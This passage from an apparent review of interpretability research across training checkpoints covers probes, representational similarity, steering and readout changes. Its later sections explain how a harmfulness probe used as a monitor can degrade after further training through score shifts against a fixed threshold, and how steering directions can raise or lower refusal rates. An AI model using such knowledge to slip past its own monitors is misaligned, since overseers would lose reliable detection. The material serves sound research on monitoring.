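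*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes trained on one checkpoint that predict benchmark performance at later ones. A probe from step 200,000 of OLMo 3 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, and one from step 400,000 of Apertus had 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Such a probe could replace some benchmark runs. However, some questions are hard at every checkpoint, so a probe might do well by learning which questions are hard, without detecting any change in the model. A useful baseline would be to predict that the later checkpoint will answer the same questions correctly as the earlier one.

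*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 finished models on 800 problems, gives reasons for caution about treating growing similarity to a stronger model as progress. On science questions, the models' hidden states were more alike (by CKA) on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved. On grade-school mathematics the reverse was true, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.86 versus 0.61). The same rise in similarity could therefore accompany success on one benchmark and failure on another.

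Even a measure that predicts the score well may be a poor target for training. Rewarding grammatical attention in BERT strengthened that attention without raising the grammar score.

### Information that the outputs do not show

If the internal change comes first, the model may hold information it does not yet use in its answers. Probes that succeed before the model does suggest this, as in the small arithmetic transformers, but a probe can also succeed for much simpler reasons.

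In a report on LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked how OLMo 3 7B represented harmful requests across 39 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful requests and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe already had an AUROC of about 0.9 near initialisation, when the network had learned almost nothing. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different words, and even a random network computes different vectors for different words.

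Rewording the test prompts lowered the AUROC at early checkpoints to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm, but left it near its maximum for violence and privacy violations. The untrained network scored close to chance only when the test's harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones, with the same structure.

They also added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the finished chat model. Without steering, that model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its answers incoherent or had no reliable effect. Small additions of directions from about step 100,000 (roughly 420 billion tokens) onward changed the refusal rate predictably, and directions from post-training had much larger effects. Adding the harmful direction could push refusals close to 100%, while subtracting it lowered them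 only modestly. So the model represents harmfulness from the start of training as measured by AUROC, but a direction that can be used for steering appears much later.

Six checkpoints are too few to date that appearance precisely. In the same model, the persona directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted could change the generated text after about 13 billion tokens of training. Those directions came from stories on matched subjects, which may be why they worked sooner. Steering the finished model also shows only what that model responds to, not how the early checkpoint used its own direction.

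A probe can still outperform a model's own answers at the end of training. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight pretrained models the coordinates of lines, circles and other elements from engineering sketches. The models had to choose which of eight relations, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint", held between two elements. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.125. Linear probes on the hidden states scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34.

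Much of the probes' success does not depend on what the models learned. The same probes scored 0.48 to 0.55 on untrained networks, and a decision-tree method scored about 0.70 on the raw coordinates. The comparison is also uneven, because the probes learned the eight labels from thousands of examples and the models received none. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such biases raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

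Liang and colleagues then gave both sides the same 400 labelled examples. Fine-tuning three of the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Probes trained on those examples reached 0.61–0.63, and decision trees reached at most 0.48. The pretrained models therefore had something useful that their first answers did not show, and a low score may greatly understate what a model can do after a little fine-tuning.

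Such information may still be in the logits when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. A's logit is always 0, and B's is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A and is wrong half the time, but the right answer can always be read from B's logit. A probe on the hidden state could therefore be right on every one of the model's errors using only information that is also in the logits.

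The test for a real loss compared two decoders, one trained on the final hidden state and the other on the logits of the candidate answers. On the recall-task errors of Pythia 1.4B's last checkpoint, the hidden-state decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%, so the hidden state had no detectable advantage. With only 20 training examples per class, the test could easily have missed an advantage.

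A clearer result came from an intervention that pushed a hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's whenever the two answers differed. At step 8,000 this lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the last checkpoint it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%, so by then the model held information that its later layers could use but ordinarily did not. The later layers may not have changed much in between, though, because at step 8,000 pushing towards the right answer already corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. Part of the later gain may come from the probe choosing the right answer more often.

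### A rising score and a flat measure

A model's scores can rise while the measure of its representations stays flat, as happened during RLVR when the probes for planted errors hardly changed. The model may represent the same information but have changed its readout, the computation that turns this information into an answer. The change may instead be in structure that the measure misses, or the test may be too weak to detect it. Moving hidden states between checkpoints or planting an artificial change can help distinguish these explanations.

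| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The readout changed | The later checkpoint keeps its higher score when given the earlier checkpoint's hidden states for the text |
| The measure misses the change | The earlier checkpoint improves when given the later one's hidden states, although the probe finds no difference between them |
| The test is too weak | The same analysis also misses an artificial change of a plausible size |

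Moving hidden states from one checkpoint to another works only if the two encode information in compatible ways. If the states have rotated and the weights have compensated, the move can fail even though the model still computes the same function.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used such transplants to study six base models and their post-trained versions. In one test, the models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". Probes at the prompt's last position separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly when the statement was negated, and post-training fixed this.

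Laubrock traced the repair in four models. From the middle layers onward, it depended on hidden states at positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In lower layers, the hidden states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. The readout explanation is therefore mostly, but not completely, right. The probes could not have shown the remaining change, because their scores were already close to the maximum and they covered only the last position.

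"Readout" also covers much more than the last matrix, W. In a second test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made these answers worse on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint after each stage, the weights that caused this were in the early layers. Yet from the middle layers onward, the change appeared only in hidden states at positions after the text. A change in early weights can thus affect how a model reads out a text more than how it represents it.

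Probes separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse. A preference for answering "human" can't reverse the ranking, because it shifts the evidence for every text by the same amount. Ranking ability is usually measured by d′, the difference between the average evidence for the two classes, in standard deviations. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across the model families. If the evidence is normally distributed, a fall from 0 to −0.34 lowers the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.4. Changing the threshold would correct the model in Ravulapalli and Chadha's example, but these models needed a different readout.

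The engineering sketches show how hard it is to identify a readout change from scores alone. With 400 examples, a linear probe did almost as well as LoRA. The probe is a new readout of unchanged hidden states, so a better readout could explain most of the gain. But LoRA modified weights throughout the network, so it may have changed the hidden states too, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Fitting the same probes after fine-tuning would help show whether it did.

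A measure may also stay flat because it tracks information that barely affects the model's answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* trained a probe on one model to predict which problems it would get right, then applied the probe to another model. The probe averaged 66% accuracy there, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the subspace the probe used for its predictions changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems that most models solved.

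The result suggests that similar hidden states need not produce similar answers in the same way, but it is weak evidence that information about correctness has no causal role. A probe only three points better than guessing may have captured little of that information, so deleting the probe's subspace could leave most of the information intact. A model can also solve a problem without using an estimate of whether it will succeed. If this probe's score stayed flat during training, that would be little evidence about whether the model was learning to solve the problems.

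### The same behaviour from different internals

When the internals change but the score does not, the model may have replaced one way of producing its answers with another. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an unusually visible example of two networks that produce the same output in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so it draws a single image. The first network draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from 15 candidates. The researchers then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent.

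The two skull images look identical, but the networks build them differently. Each hidden neuron has a value at every pixel, so those values can also be drawn as an image. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, but it appears only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing weights in the trained network distorts the skull without any clear pattern.

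Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one shared computation, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They also checked whether the trained network was a rotated version of an orderly one. Its principal components also looked disordered, as did the images produced by moving the weights in random directions.

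It is much less clear whether language models have this problem. Picbreeder users kept choosing images and breeding variants of them, which favoured networks that vary in orderly ways. The trained network only had to match a single picture, so nothing in its training rewarded useful variations. A language model has to handle a huge range of texts with the same weights, which may favour sharing representations between them. Kumar and colleagues' position paper offers only suggestive examples from language models. In one, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese.

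If a model's hidden states change but its benchmark score doesn't, the test may be too easy or too narrow, which more varied questions would show. A benchmark that asked only about stationery, for example, would miss a weakness on other subjects. Alternatively, the hidden states may have changed in a way that makes no difference, such as a rotation that later weights compensate for. Real differences in implementation should appear when someone alters the model's internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes networks with fractured representations as agreeing on ordinary inputs but responding differently to such interventions.

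Similar internal representations do not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* tracked models as they trained on an artificial language and found that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions.

An explanation found at one checkpoint may fail at the next, even if every benchmark score is the same. In Pythia, individual name-mover heads stopped copying names while other heads took over. A description of the whole algorithm would still have been correct after that change, but instructions for disabling one particular head would no longer have worked. Repeating the original ablation at the new checkpoint is a better way to test an explanation than comparing scores.

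### Does a finished model need its history?

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra argues that studying a model's training history protects researchers from plausible but false explanations. A finished model may contain leftovers from earlier in training, side effects of training, and structures that more important ones once depended on. She advises repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that without understanding a model's origins, one doesn't understand "why anything works".

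A counterargument is that a model's history affects its answers only through its current weights. Two models with the same architecture and identical weights would answer identically, even if one had trained for months and someone had typed in the other's weights by hand. Everything about how the model computes an answer can therefore be found in the finished network. The skull networks support this view, since changing the weights of the finished networks revealed the difference between them. Nanda and colleagues likewise used their network's final weights to work out how it adds, and only then used the checkpoints to study how the algorithm had formed.

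Saphra replies that, in practice, researchers can usually make only limited changes to a few units at a time, so they may miss interactions between features. Larger changes can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave erratically even if the altered part was unimportant. Looking at earlier checkpoints can help rule out explanations that fit the finished model by accident.

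Some questions also can't be answered from finished models. Saphra and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into clusters that generalised differently. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, so it is unlikely that one cluster consisted of slower models that would eventually join the other.

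The two positions are closer than they look. Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, and that static analysis can show that a neuron responds to some property or that information is accessible. A good intervention on the finished model should count for more than any account of its training when explaining how the model produces its answers. Researchers need checkpoints to explain why training produced that mechanism and to judge whether more training is likely to replace it.

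### Reusing a probe on later checkpoints

A probe fitted at one checkpoint often still works at the next, even though the representations keep moving. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on base models, then applied them to versions that had since been distilled (trained on another model's outputs) or instruction-tuned. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the change in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

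If the hidden states in each class are spread equally in all directions, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is why a turn of this size makes the probe only slightly worse. The fraction is 96% at 17° and 82% at 35°. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the old one would have about 0.94 or 0.91. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so even a probe that is 35° off is much closer to the best direction than a random one would be.

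How well a probe works also depends on when in training it was fitted. Maruyama and Pace tested fixed harmfulness directions across the OLMo 3 run. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse in post-training, while directions from about step 80,000 onward worked in both. However, this test used the original prompts, whose words alone can separate the classes, so the directions may have kept working partly because of those words. Ravulapalli and Chadha found, on public checkpoints of a model trained to write code, that reinforcement learning can also make a probe fitted earlier less accurate.

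A probe can become less useful as a monitor even if its AUROC doesn't change, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks requests, and a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for safe requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags anything above 1. It catches 84% of harmful requests and flags 16% of safe ones. If further training adds 1 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but the monitor now flags half of the safe requests.

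Anyone reusing a probe should keep a set of labelled examples, run the old probe on them at the new checkpoint, and fit a new probe for comparison. If both probes separate the examples well but the old one flags too many or too few, it needs a new threshold. If only the new probe separates them well, the direction that represents the information has changed. If neither does, the information may no longer be linearly decodable at that layer, though it might be at another.

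A classifier that sees only the text is an essential control, because a probe that relies on alarming words will transfer well to any model that represents those words. Tsatsos found that the probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench, where they flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were not. When a probe transfers between checkpoints, its mistakes therefore transfer too.

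The labelled examples also need to resemble the texts the probe will be used on. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts were written by people or AI. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material, but it tended to rate AI-written chat messages as more human than those written by people. A probe trained on news in the base model made the same error on chat messages, yet it would have passed a check on news texts alone at every checkpoint.
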